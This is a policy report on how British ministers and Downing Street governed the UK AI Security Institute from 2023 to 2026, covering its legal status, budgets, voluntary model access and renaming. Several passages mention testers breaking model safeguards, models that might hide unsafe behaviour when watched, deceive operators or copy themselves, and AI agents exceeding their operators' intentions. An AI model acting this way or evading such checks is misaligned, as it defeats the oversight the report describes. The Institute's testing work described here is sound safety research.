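# Ministerial and Downing Street oversight of the UK AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2025

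## Who stands above the Institute, and what can they decide?

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, whose abilities and risks researchers understand least. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it was renamed on 14 February 2025. Its researchers try to find out what a new model could help a person do, such as run a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and how easily an attacker can get past the developer's safeguards. According to its website, it has more than 100 technical staff, who test leading models before and after release and brief policymakers in Britain and allied governments. One team needed about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and get hacking tips from it, according to *Inside the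 British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The team shares such findings with the company, which then tries to fix the weakness.

The Institute is barely separate from the government in law. It began as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had set up in February 2023. A DSIT procurement notice, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, described it as a directorate of the department, meaning a block of civil servants under a director. No Act of Parliament created it, though Labour ministers later talked of an AI bill that would give it a statutory footing. By contrast, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another research body on DSIT's budget, has its own 2022 Act, which bars ministers from dissolving it in its first ten years. The Institute has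 no such protection, and ministers could set its name, scope, budget and leadership by announcement.

### The chain of responsibility

A British prime minister appoints ministers, creates and abolishes departments, and decides which department does what, mostly without a vote in Parliament. Sunak used these powers to create DSIT. In April 2023 he and the technology secretary, the cabinet minister in charge of DSIT, announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, which was later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and became the Institute that November.

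The technology secretary held most of the direct power. Michelle Donelan presented the founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament and wrote its foreword. Her Labour successor, Peter Kyle, renamed the Institute. The secretary also controlled the departmental budget that funded the Institute, within limits the Treasury set.

Below the secretary of state, a junior minister handled AI day to day, made announcements and answered questions. The evidence that this minister's brief included the Institute is clearest for Kanishka Narayan. *Kanishka Narayan*, a profile by the political monitoring firm Dods Political Intelligence, lists the Institute among his duties from September 2025. His predecessor, Feryal Clark, had AI in her title and spoke for the government when the Institute opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers, as Government Technology's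 *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported. Judging by his title, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI and intellectual property, probably held the brief under Sunak. Because Camrose sat in the House of Lords, Donelan answered on AI in the Commons, as did Paul Scully and then Saqib Bhatti, who both held the technology and digital economy brief.

| Office | Holder | In post |
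|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | October 2022 to July 2024 |
| | Keir Starmer (Labour) | July 2024 to July 2026 |
| | Andy Burnham (Labour) | from July 2026 |
| Technology secretary | Michelle Donelan | February 2023 to July 2024 |
| | Chloe Smith (Donelan's maternity cover) | April to July 2023 |
| | Peter Kyle | July 2024 to September 2025 |
| | Liz Kendall | September 2025 to July 2026 |
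| Junior minister | Viscount Camrose (AI and intellectual property) | March 2023 to July 2024 |
| | Paul Scully (technology and the digital economy) | February to November 2023 |
| | Saqib Bhatti (technology and the digital economy) | November 2023 to July 2024 |
| | Feryal Clark (AI and digital government) | July 2024 to September 2025 |
| | Kanishka Narayan (AI and online safety) | September 2025 to July 2026 |
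| | Kanishka Narayan (AI, as minister of state) | from July 2026 |

The permanent secretary, the civil servant who runs DSIT, answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money. Emran Mian took that post in June 2025. Under him, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025), a director general for AI was responsible for both "AI opportunities" and the Institute, so one official oversaw both the promotion and the testing of AI. Oliver Ilott held that role on an interim basis from August 2025. His official UK government biography, *Ollie Ilott*, describes him as a founding director of the Institute.

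Under the founding paper, the Institute was to have a chief executive, but the person running it day to day has been called the director. Adam Beaumont, a former senior AI official at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in the spring of 2026, and Henry de Zoete had the job by that November. The director has some choice over what to work on, because DSIT left the Institute free to adjust its activities as long as it kept to its overall mission, which was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

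Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, has chaired the organisation since June 2023, and his position never fitted neatly into this hierarchy. The government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, then Sunak and Chloe Smith, as Computer Weekly noted in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. So in 2023 the chair could go straight to Downing Street without passing through a junior minister or a permanent secretary. When the Taskforce became the Institute, DSIT kept Hogarth as chair and kept his advisory board, but the founding paper doesn't mention his reporting line. It is unclear whether he formally kept his direct route to the prime minister.

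### Limits in the founding paper

The Institute these people oversaw had very little power over anyone else. DSIT wrote in November 2023 that the Institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not designate any AI system as "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release one. Its evaluations were not pass/fail tests and set no conditions that a company had to meet.

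DSIT gave a technical reason for not labelling models "safe". Tests may miss the limits of what a model can do and cannot guarantee that safeguards work, so the evidence could not support such a label. That seems right, but it does less to explain why nobody else in government received the power to act on a bad result. DSIT expected the tests to provide early warning and inform the decisions of governments and companies. In practice, companies still decided whether to release their models.

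Access to models was also voluntary, and no minister could order a developer to hand one over. The leading companies had promised the Taskforce priority access, but DSIT wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the Institute. The Institute has still gained access. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public over cybersecurity fears. The Star reported that the Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for testing, and that it released findings six days after the announcement. Anthropic itself decided both to withhold the model from the public and to share it with the Institute. According to the same report, the Institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their top models.

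### Money

Sunak's government gave the Taskforce an initial £100 million in 2023. The Taskforce also had to find uses for AI in public services and build up British AI capability, so the sum was not simply the Institute's starting budget. Those jobs stayed with other DSIT teams when the Institute split off. DSIT promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount until the end of the decade, provided the Institute could show that it still needed the money.

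Firmer numbers came with the 2025 spending review, in which the Treasury fixed departmental budgets for several years ahead. DSIT (2025), in its research and development plans to 2029/30, put the Institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years after that. This is a cut of about 9 per cent before inflation, although DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations". The Institute receives roughly £4 of every £1,000 in the department's research budget. DSIT added that its figures were a guide, and that it might move money away from programmes that underspent or performed poorly.

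Civil Service World's *Spending Review* counted the £240 million as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for growth and adoption. Ministers also decide how much computing power the Institute can use, which matters because it tests large models. In July 2025 DSIT guaranteed the Institute dedicated access to public supercomputers.

In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the Institute, equal to half its four-year allocation (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Within about sixteen months, ministers had planned a small cut and then a large increase, and neither required a change to the Institute's legal position.

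### What Parliament can ask

Parliament received the founding paper as a command paper, which the government lays before both Houses without needing a vote. Since then, MPs and peers have mostly had to work through ministers. Any member can put a written question, and a minister must reply in public, but the reply can contain little detail. On 21 October 2025, DSIT minister Ian Murray answered a question about the department's budget by giving totals in the tens of billions and referring the questioner to two pages of the spending review (*Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). DSIT published the Institute's own budget line nine days later.

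Ministers can also volunteer information in a written statement. Kyle made one about the Institute on 24 February 2025, ten days after it took its new name, and a colleague repeated it in the Lords (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the Commons that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended in several incidents over the summer, including one that the Institute had reported. This is perhaps the best example of the system working as intended, because a minister accounted to Parliament for something that happened in the Institute's own tests.

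Select committees, the cross-party groups of members that follow particular departments, can take evidence from ministers and officials at greater length. Their chairs form the Liaison Committee, which questions the prime minister. Burnham told the committee on 30 November 2026 that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation, so the government was still relying on requests three years on.

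The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, can examine whether a department got value for money. It could therefore examine whether the Institute had spent £66 million well. It could not examine whether ministers had given the Institute the right remit, because it does not question the government's policy objectives.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

Burnham abolished DSIT within days of taking office in July 2026. The government divided the department's work among others and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of Whitehall, according to its 22 July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. Responsibility for AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services moved there too. The government said it closed DSIT because technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy"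 and would do more good inside the departments for business, culture and public services. It said it brought AI to the centre because getting the civil service to use it was urgent, and did not mention testing.

Two days later the government specified that the Institute would sit in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. It shares that office with a new AI Taskforce, which is unrelated to the 2023 one and is meant to promote growth and improve public services. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Narayan leads the Taskforce, which reports to him and to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports to Burnham. The announcement gives no reporting lines for the Institute. Narayan now attends cabinet, though Dods Political Intelligence points out that he is not a full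 member and lacks a secretary of state's control over spending.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, called DSIT's closure a mistake. Heloise Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, argued that DSIT had just got through the disruption of being set up, and that a reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. She wrote that DSIT could consider AI alongside other new technologies and the government's digital services, whereas the AI minister now works across two departments, neither of which runs those services. She thought that if Burnham doubted DSIT was effective, he should have given it more backing.

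Her case is strong on the adoption of AI in public services, where the Cabinet Office had struggled with digital reform before DSIT existed. It applies less to the Institute, whose testing depends more on AI companies and the security agencies than on the team that runs government websites. The more obvious effect on the Institute has been closeness to the prime minister. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced a new vice-chair in the names of Burnham and Narayan (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). At the end of November two of the Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and he asked for the letter to be made public the same afternoon he faced the Liaison Committee.

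## How did Rishi Sunak and Michelle Donelan describe AI risk, and what did they ask of the Institute?

On 24 May 2023, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. Chloe Smith, standing in for Donelan, also attended. The joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists the risks they discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". An existential threat is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. According to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*, this was the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged such a threat from AI.

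Two people with knowledge of the meeting gave TIME a fuller account, published in *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). They said that after polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration was the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The Center published it on 30 May, six days after the meeting, so either Sunak had seen it early or the sources merged two conversations.

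TIME also reported that all three men agreed that day to let British officials test their models before release, but in the joint statement they promised only to work closely with the Taskforce.

### The deal on access to models

Sunak (2023) made the promise public on 12 June in his *PM London Tech Week speech*, announcing that the three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The wording was loose enough that a company could arguably give the Taskforce priority over other researchers without giving it access before the public.

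TIME found that Downing Street had negotiated the wording but not the technical details. In the following weeks the government asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, study its internal workings and alter it. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments, democratic or not, might then demand the same. Officials soon realised they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake. They also concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them.

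If the Taskforce tested a model on its developer's computers, the developer's staff could watch, and some researchers worried that the company might then adjust the model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, explained that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that gives expert help with the first could do so with the second. He also thought that outsiders could not run some important experiments with the access they had, and he didn't rule out asking for model weights again.

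Sunak announced a wider deal on 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models before release. He said the Institute would be ready for the next generation of models in 2024. The official text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. It does not name China, which had signed the summit's general declaration on risk the day before. In the text's opening, which is more cautious than the speech, the participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together.

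The evidence on whether companies kept to the deal is incomplete. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the Institute found a problem. According to China Daily, the Financial Times's sources stressed that no law required the companies to change or delay a product. In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not.

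On 17 April, Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, asked Donelan in the chamber whether the Institute had seen the models due out shortly, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan declined to name any model because the information was "highly commercially sensitive". She said the government expected "relevant action" where the Institute found risks (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024).

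Clark's committee, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was not satisfied. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May, it cited the Politico report and warned that a lack of access, if true, would undermine the Institute's mission. It asked the government to list the models tested before release, summarise the findings, disclose any changes that developers had made or refused to make, and name any company that had denied access, with its reasons. The general election was five weeks away, so the next government was left to reply.

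On 21 June, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and disclosed that the Institute had already tested it. Hersey wrote in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (2024) that the Institute was understood to have previously received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI had released GPT-4o the month before, which suggests it did not give the Institute access before the release. TIME later identified the Google model as Gemini Ultra, and two of its sources said the test had found no significant new risks.

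So at least two companies had honoured the deal at least once by the time Sunak left office in July 2024. Labour ministers kept Donelan's approach, so outsiders can't give a much more precise count. When asked in January 2026 about four companies' latest models, Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing (*Parallel Parliament's Artificial Intelligence (2026)*).

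### Sunak's case for testing without a law

Sunak made his fullest argument about AI risk at the Royal Society in London, a week before the summit. The government had just published its own analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) first warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. He then said that terrorists could use AI, and that criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse. He listed loss of control last, the risk that people could no longer direct or stop a very capable system, and called it the "most unlikely but extreme" case.

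He then quoted the extinction statement in full and told his audience that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over this risk "right now". He added that some experts thought it would never happen. He said he was acting anyway because the consequences would be very serious if it did, and because many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. This is a reasonable way to treat an unlikely disaster, but Sunak gave no probability or timescale, and he did not describe any finding that would change his advice not to worry yet.

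Sunak justified the Institute by arguing that only the developers were testing AI for safety, and that even they did not always understand what their models might become able to do. He said they were also competing to build the best models quickly, and that the country should therefore not rely on them "marking their own homework". He argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that only states had the power and legitimacy to keep people safe.

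Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate", partly because he had a presumption in favour of innovation and partly because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. When reporters questioned the voluntary arrangement, he added that "legislation takes time, and we need to move faster", according to Data Center Dynamics.

Lack of understanding was a good argument against some laws, such as rules on what a model must not be able to do, because nobody in 2023 knew enough to write them. It was a much weaker argument against a duty to hand over new models for testing. Parliament could have written that duty without knowing what the tests would find, and the results would have supplied some of the missing understanding.

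Sunak's point about competition also applies to outside testing, though he did not take it that far. If rivalry gives a company a reason to skimp on its own tests, it also gives the company a reason to withhold a model from an outside tester or ignore the results. The Institute could test a model only when the company chose to provide it.

There were practical reasons for caution, though. Britain had little jurisdiction over the largest developers, which were mostly American, and a voluntary scheme let testing begin at once. But the scheme also left the Institute dependent on the companies. Irving acknowledged to TIME that the Institute wanted to preserve its relationships with them, and in a purely voluntary system it had little choice.

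### The complaint about present harms

Trade unions and campaign groups complained in an open letter before the summit that Sunak's focus on remote catastrophes neglected the harm AI was already doing to workers and the public. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took a milder version of this view in 2024, saying that the government should not ignore existential risk but that policy should "primarily focus on the here and now".

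In his Royal Society speech, Sunak asked the Institute to explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. A week later, DSIT included discrimination, privacy and psychological harm in the Institute's founding paper. Both the speech and the paper therefore covered present harms, contrary to the charge that Sunak left them out.

The critics had a better case about priorities. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs that the companies had agreed to pre-release testing "for the most extreme risks", which would leave out most everyday harms. In January 2025, TIME listed the Institute's typical work as covering weapons, cyber-attacks, autonomy, broken safeguards and the manipulation of users. The list did not include bias, which Labour removed from the remit the following month.

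### Donelan's instructions

Donelan's foreword to the founding paper was more dramatic than Sunak's speech. She called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. She wrote that AI could lead to a world without cancer, or could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". She accepted that some of the risks were contentious, but quoted the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good's remark that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

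The mission Donelan gave the Institute, to "minimise surprise", is narrower than this language suggests, because it only required the Institute to find things out. If the Institute warned ministers that a model was dangerous and the company released it anyway, it would still have done what she asked. She wanted it to move the debate away from speculation and towards evidence, and DSIT chose four areas for the first tests.

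| Area | What the tests were to examine |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Whether a model helps someone commit cybercrime, acquire weapons, misuse biology or chemistry, or run large disinformation campaigns |
| Societal impacts | Biased outputs, discrimination, loss of privacy, psychological effects, manipulation, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions |
| System safety and security | How attackers get past a model's safeguards or exploit poorly protected weights, and what might stop them |
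| Loss of control | Whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt when people try to intervene |

Sunak had presented loss of control as the least likely danger, but DSIT's founding paper listed it as one of four priorities. DSIT wrote that, as part of this work, the Institute might track whether people could use AI to build more powerful AI, which could bring rapid advances. DSIT also wrote that existing safeguards could not stop determined people from misusing the models already on sale.

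Donelan defended the lack of AI legislation before Clark's committee, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, on 13 December 2023 (*Oral evidence*, 2023). She ruled out an AI bill in that session of Parliament but accepted that every government would "have to legislate eventually". She said a law took about a year to pass, while the next models would arrive within six months. That was a good reason to start testing without a law, but the government could have drafted one at the same time.

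Clark pointed out to Donelan that, in its March 2023 white paper, her department had expected regulators to be given a legal duty to take account of its AI principles. He asked why this could not be done with a single-clause bill. Donelan replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that one aspect. Stephen Metcalfe, another Conservative on the committee, agreed with her about waiting. He said people kept calling for legislation without telling him what it should contain.

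At the same hearing, Donelan said that the Institute had evaluated some older models but not the next generation, which was not ready. The Labour MP Graham Stringer relayed a suggestion from academics at Harvard that the people running AI companies had little regard for democracy. Donelan rejected this, saying that in her experience company leaders were uneasy about judging their own work, and she took their promises at Bletchley as proof.

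MPs also pressed Donelan about conflicts of interest inside the Institute. She answered that anyone who knew the field well enough to be useful would have some. Her permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, said she had reviewed all of Hogarth's investments with him and that he had agreed to sell those within the Taskforce's scope, at their value when he was appointed. DSIT would not publish a running account of the sales. When Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour member, said the committee had to take Munby's word for it, Munby replied that the process usually worked this way in government.

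In February 2024 Donelan's department published its response to the consultation on the white paper. It kept the original plan, in which existing regulators apply five broad principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, to AI in their own fields. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), Donelan summarised the additions as new funding and guidance for regulators, and a central team in DSIT to monitor risks. The committee called the £10 million announced for regulators "clearly insufficient".

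An agreement with the United States in April 2024 had more effect on the Institute's work. The two countries' institutes planned a joint programme with at least one shared test of a publicly available model. Anthropic said that the American institute received the British results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the two institutes' joint testing of an upgraded version before its release on 22 October. TIME reported that, in joint tests, a version of Claude did better than any other model the institutes had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research, and that the testers could "routinely" get around its safeguards.

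Donelan's junior ministers said less on the record about these questions. Scully gave the Commons a written update after the summit, which a colleague repeated in the Lords (*UK Parliament's Update on the AI Safety Summit (2023)*). He followed Sunak closely, writing that the country had to tackle the risks of AI to seize its benefits. Camrose said more about oversight. When a peer asked how the Institute would report to Parliament, he replied in May 2024 that it reported directly to the technology secretary, who would update Parliament "in the usual way". He added that the Institute would publish findings where commercial and security concerns allowed (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024)).

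### Sunak's post at Anthropic

Sunak later became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the Institute tests. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vets former ministers' jobs, set the terms of the role in September 2025. According to its *Business Appointment Application* (2025), he was to advise the company's leaders on strategy, the world economy and geopolitics. He said he would give the pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had set up with his wife.

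The committee barred Sunak from using privileged information from his time in office, with no end date. For two years after he left office, he could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, approach it on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government work. He also could not advise on matters that conflicted with his decisions as prime minister. He had already been out of office for 14 months, so these limits lasted about ten more months and lapsed in July 2026.

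The committee did not think anyone could reasonably see Sunak's job with Anthropic as a reward. It found that he had made no decision specific to the company and had met it only in groups, including at Downing Street in May 2023. Sunak listed the Institute among the policies he had worked on and cited its new name as one sign that policy had since changed.

The Cabinet Office told the committee that the government's agreements with Anthropic all came after Sunak left office. The two it cited were both from 2025, but Sunak had announced in June 2023 that Anthropic had promised early access.

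## What did Labour's ministers change?

Labour fought the July 2024 election on a promise to put part of Sunak's voluntary system into law. Its manifesto, as quoted in Computer Weekly, pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, said in February 2024 that a Labour government would bring in a statutory code requiring AI companies to share information about their tests.

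### The AI bill

In that July's King's Speech, which listed the new government's planned laws, ministers again promised requirements for the developers of the most powerful models. The law firm Bird & Bird noted that neither the speech nor the briefing notes explained what the requirements would be.

At a Financial Times conference in November 2024, Kyle said a bill would make the voluntary agreement on testing legally binding on the leading developers, though he also said the agreement was "working, it's a good code", as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. Tech Monitor reported that he expected to legislate in 2025. The bill would also make the Institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Kyle said this would give it "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens".

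The following month he assured MPs that the law would impose no stricter conditions on companies than the voluntary code, as Hersey (2024) reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*. The bill would still have made cooperation compulsory, and civil servants would have had to define "early or priority access", Sunak's phrase from 2023.

The government made the second promise, to put the Institute on a statutory footing, in its reply to the Commons science committee's May 2024 report. According to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would consult shortly.

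When Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, he said Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it, so that any rules would be proportionate and based on science. Sunak had made a similar argument. Starmer's position did not strictly contradict Kyle's bill, which would mainly have made testing compulsory, but it gave ministers a respectable reason to wait.

Labour's ministers held off on giving the Institute statutory powers. In July 2025 an MP or peer asked whether Kyle planned to do so. Feryal Clark, the junior minister for AI, replied that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. She did not say whether he planned to grant the powers, and she did not mention the Institute.

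Kyle had postponed the bill by the time he left DSIT in September 2025. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI* reported that his official reason was that he wanted a more comprehensive package, but that some people, whom it did not name, thought he wanted to avoid angering the Trump administration. Campaigners and lawmakers had also delayed a separate data bill over the use of copyrighted work to train AI, and an AI bill risked reopening that fight. At the time, the industry expected a consultation within weeks.

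### The new name

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He told an audience concerned mainly with defence and foreign policy that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". But he also reported that in the previous year AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that the Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every model it had tested. He thought it "almost certain" that the relevant capabilities would keep improving.

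Kyle's main reason for the change was that it matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said the institute's staff were scientists who did not look into freedom of speech or decide what counted as bias. He also argued that security would help adoption, because businesses would only use AI if they could trust it.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the new remit in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee. He told her that other DSIT programmes would deal with bias. These were the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance (methods of checking that an AI system is trustworthy). He did not suggest that either would test frontier models before release, so the government may have given up its best chance of finding bias in them early.

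| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | Kyle's remit, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Stayed, with help from the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory |
| Cyber-attacks | Included | Stayed, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Other crime | No separate team | Added: a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, covering fraud and child sexual abuse |
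| Bias and discrimination | Included | Dropped |
| Freedom of speech | Not a test area, though disinformation was | Ruled out |
| Loss of control | One of four test areas | Stayed in Kyle's speech, but absent from the press release |

The word "security" had also changed meaning. In the founding paper's list of test areas, it referred to protecting AI systems from attackers. Kyle used it for a class of risks that AI poses to the country. The Institute still did the older kind of security work by testing safeguards, but its new name also covered weapons and crime.

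Ministers were not entirely consistent about whether they had changed anything. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (DSIT, 2025) quoted Kyle as saying that the Institute's work "won't change", and in his written statement to the UK Parliament he described its priorities as those the team had "always focussed on". Hogarth likewise said the Institute had focused on security from the start.

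This is a plausible account of how the staff spent most of their time, but it is wrong about the remit, which in 2023 covered bias and misinformation. Meyer (2025) pointed out in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the Institute had even invited grant applications on these subjects.

Meyer also thought that the Institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok", but Kyle's speech shows that it still was. Meyer's article first appeared the evening before the speech, American time, and the press release leaves the subject out. In the speech, Kyle said the Institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic", particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In both the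 letter and the written statement, he repeated a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

In a new instruction that drew less attention, Kyle told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. Earlier in the speech he had mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model had just surprised the industry. Anybody can download the weights of an open model, so the Institute can test it without asking the developer. The lack of a law on access therefore mattered less for these models. Kyle said that Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

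### Critics at home and the view from Washington

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to consider bias and discrimination a priority. He said it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with harms that the government had previously promised to tackle through the AI Security Institute. Kyle later partly answered this in a letter to Onwurah.

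Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She argued that these models are themselves a security risk, because they have cyber vulnerabilities and an adversary can extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She welcomed the possibility that the AI Security Institute might investigate these risks. But she warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would declare the systems safe too early, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships.

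The Institute had never certified a model as safe, but a defence official who knew it had tested one could easily treat the test as approval.

Meyer suggested that the new remit was part of a British strategy to fall into line with President Trump. Earlier that week Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration from the AI summit in Paris, where Vice-President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Trump had just revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered civil liberties among other things.

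The claim that ministers renamed the Institute to please Washington rests on circumstantial evidence, but the wording of the announcement partly supports it. Kyle made a point of ruling out work on freedom of speech, although DSIT had never made it one of the Institute's test areas. That makes more sense as reassurance to American politicians who associated "AI safety" with censorship. But Kyle also called loss of control catastrophic three days after Vance's summit ended, which he had no need to do if he only wanted to please Washington. He explained the change by citing public expectations, which fits either reading. The new name probably described work the Institute was mostly doing already, and ministers probably also saw that Washington would like it.

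### The agreement with Anthropic

On the day he renamed the Institute, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic. DSIT's new Sovereign AI unit, which promotes British AI capability, had negotiated it. The two sides were to explore how Anthropic's assistant, Claude, could improve public services and help scientists make discoveries. Britain would also use Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on anonymised conversations with Claude to study how people use AI at work. Meyer reported that neither side disclosed financial terms and that the deal was not exclusive. DSIT said it would seek similar agreements with other leading companies.

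Amodei said in the same press release that Anthropic would continue to work closely with the Institute on evaluating AI. One secretary of state was now responsible both for testing Anthropic's models and for a partnership that might bring them into government. Khlaaf objected to this arrangement. The published terms gave Anthropic no say over the Institute's tests, but a bad result would now have been awkward for the department as well as the company. An arm's-length Institute, which Kyle had promised three months earlier, would have reduced that problem.

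### Liz Kendall

Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025 and talked about AI mainly in terms of growth, jobs and children's online safety. She opened with these subjects when she gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 3 March 2026 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). The members reached frontier AI only in the last few minutes.

She then praised Sunak for setting up the Institute, and said politicians do not usually praise their opponents. She compared it to NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the health service, because other countries had copied both. The comparison is generous, since NICE's decisions affect which drugs the health service pays for, while the Institute's findings are not binding. She also said that in her experience the people most ambitious for the technology were often the most responsible.

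Baroness Jones of Whitchurch reminded the witnesses of the promised statutory footing and asked how the Institute could intervene if it found something really dangerous. Emran Mian, the permanent secretary, answered that the government relied on collaboration, and that companies had responded well by strengthening their models' safeguards. He did not name any power to stop a release. Kendall spoke about chatbots and children, where she was closing gaps in the law. She said yes when Jones asked whether the plan was therefore to act case by case, without an overall statutory responsibility.

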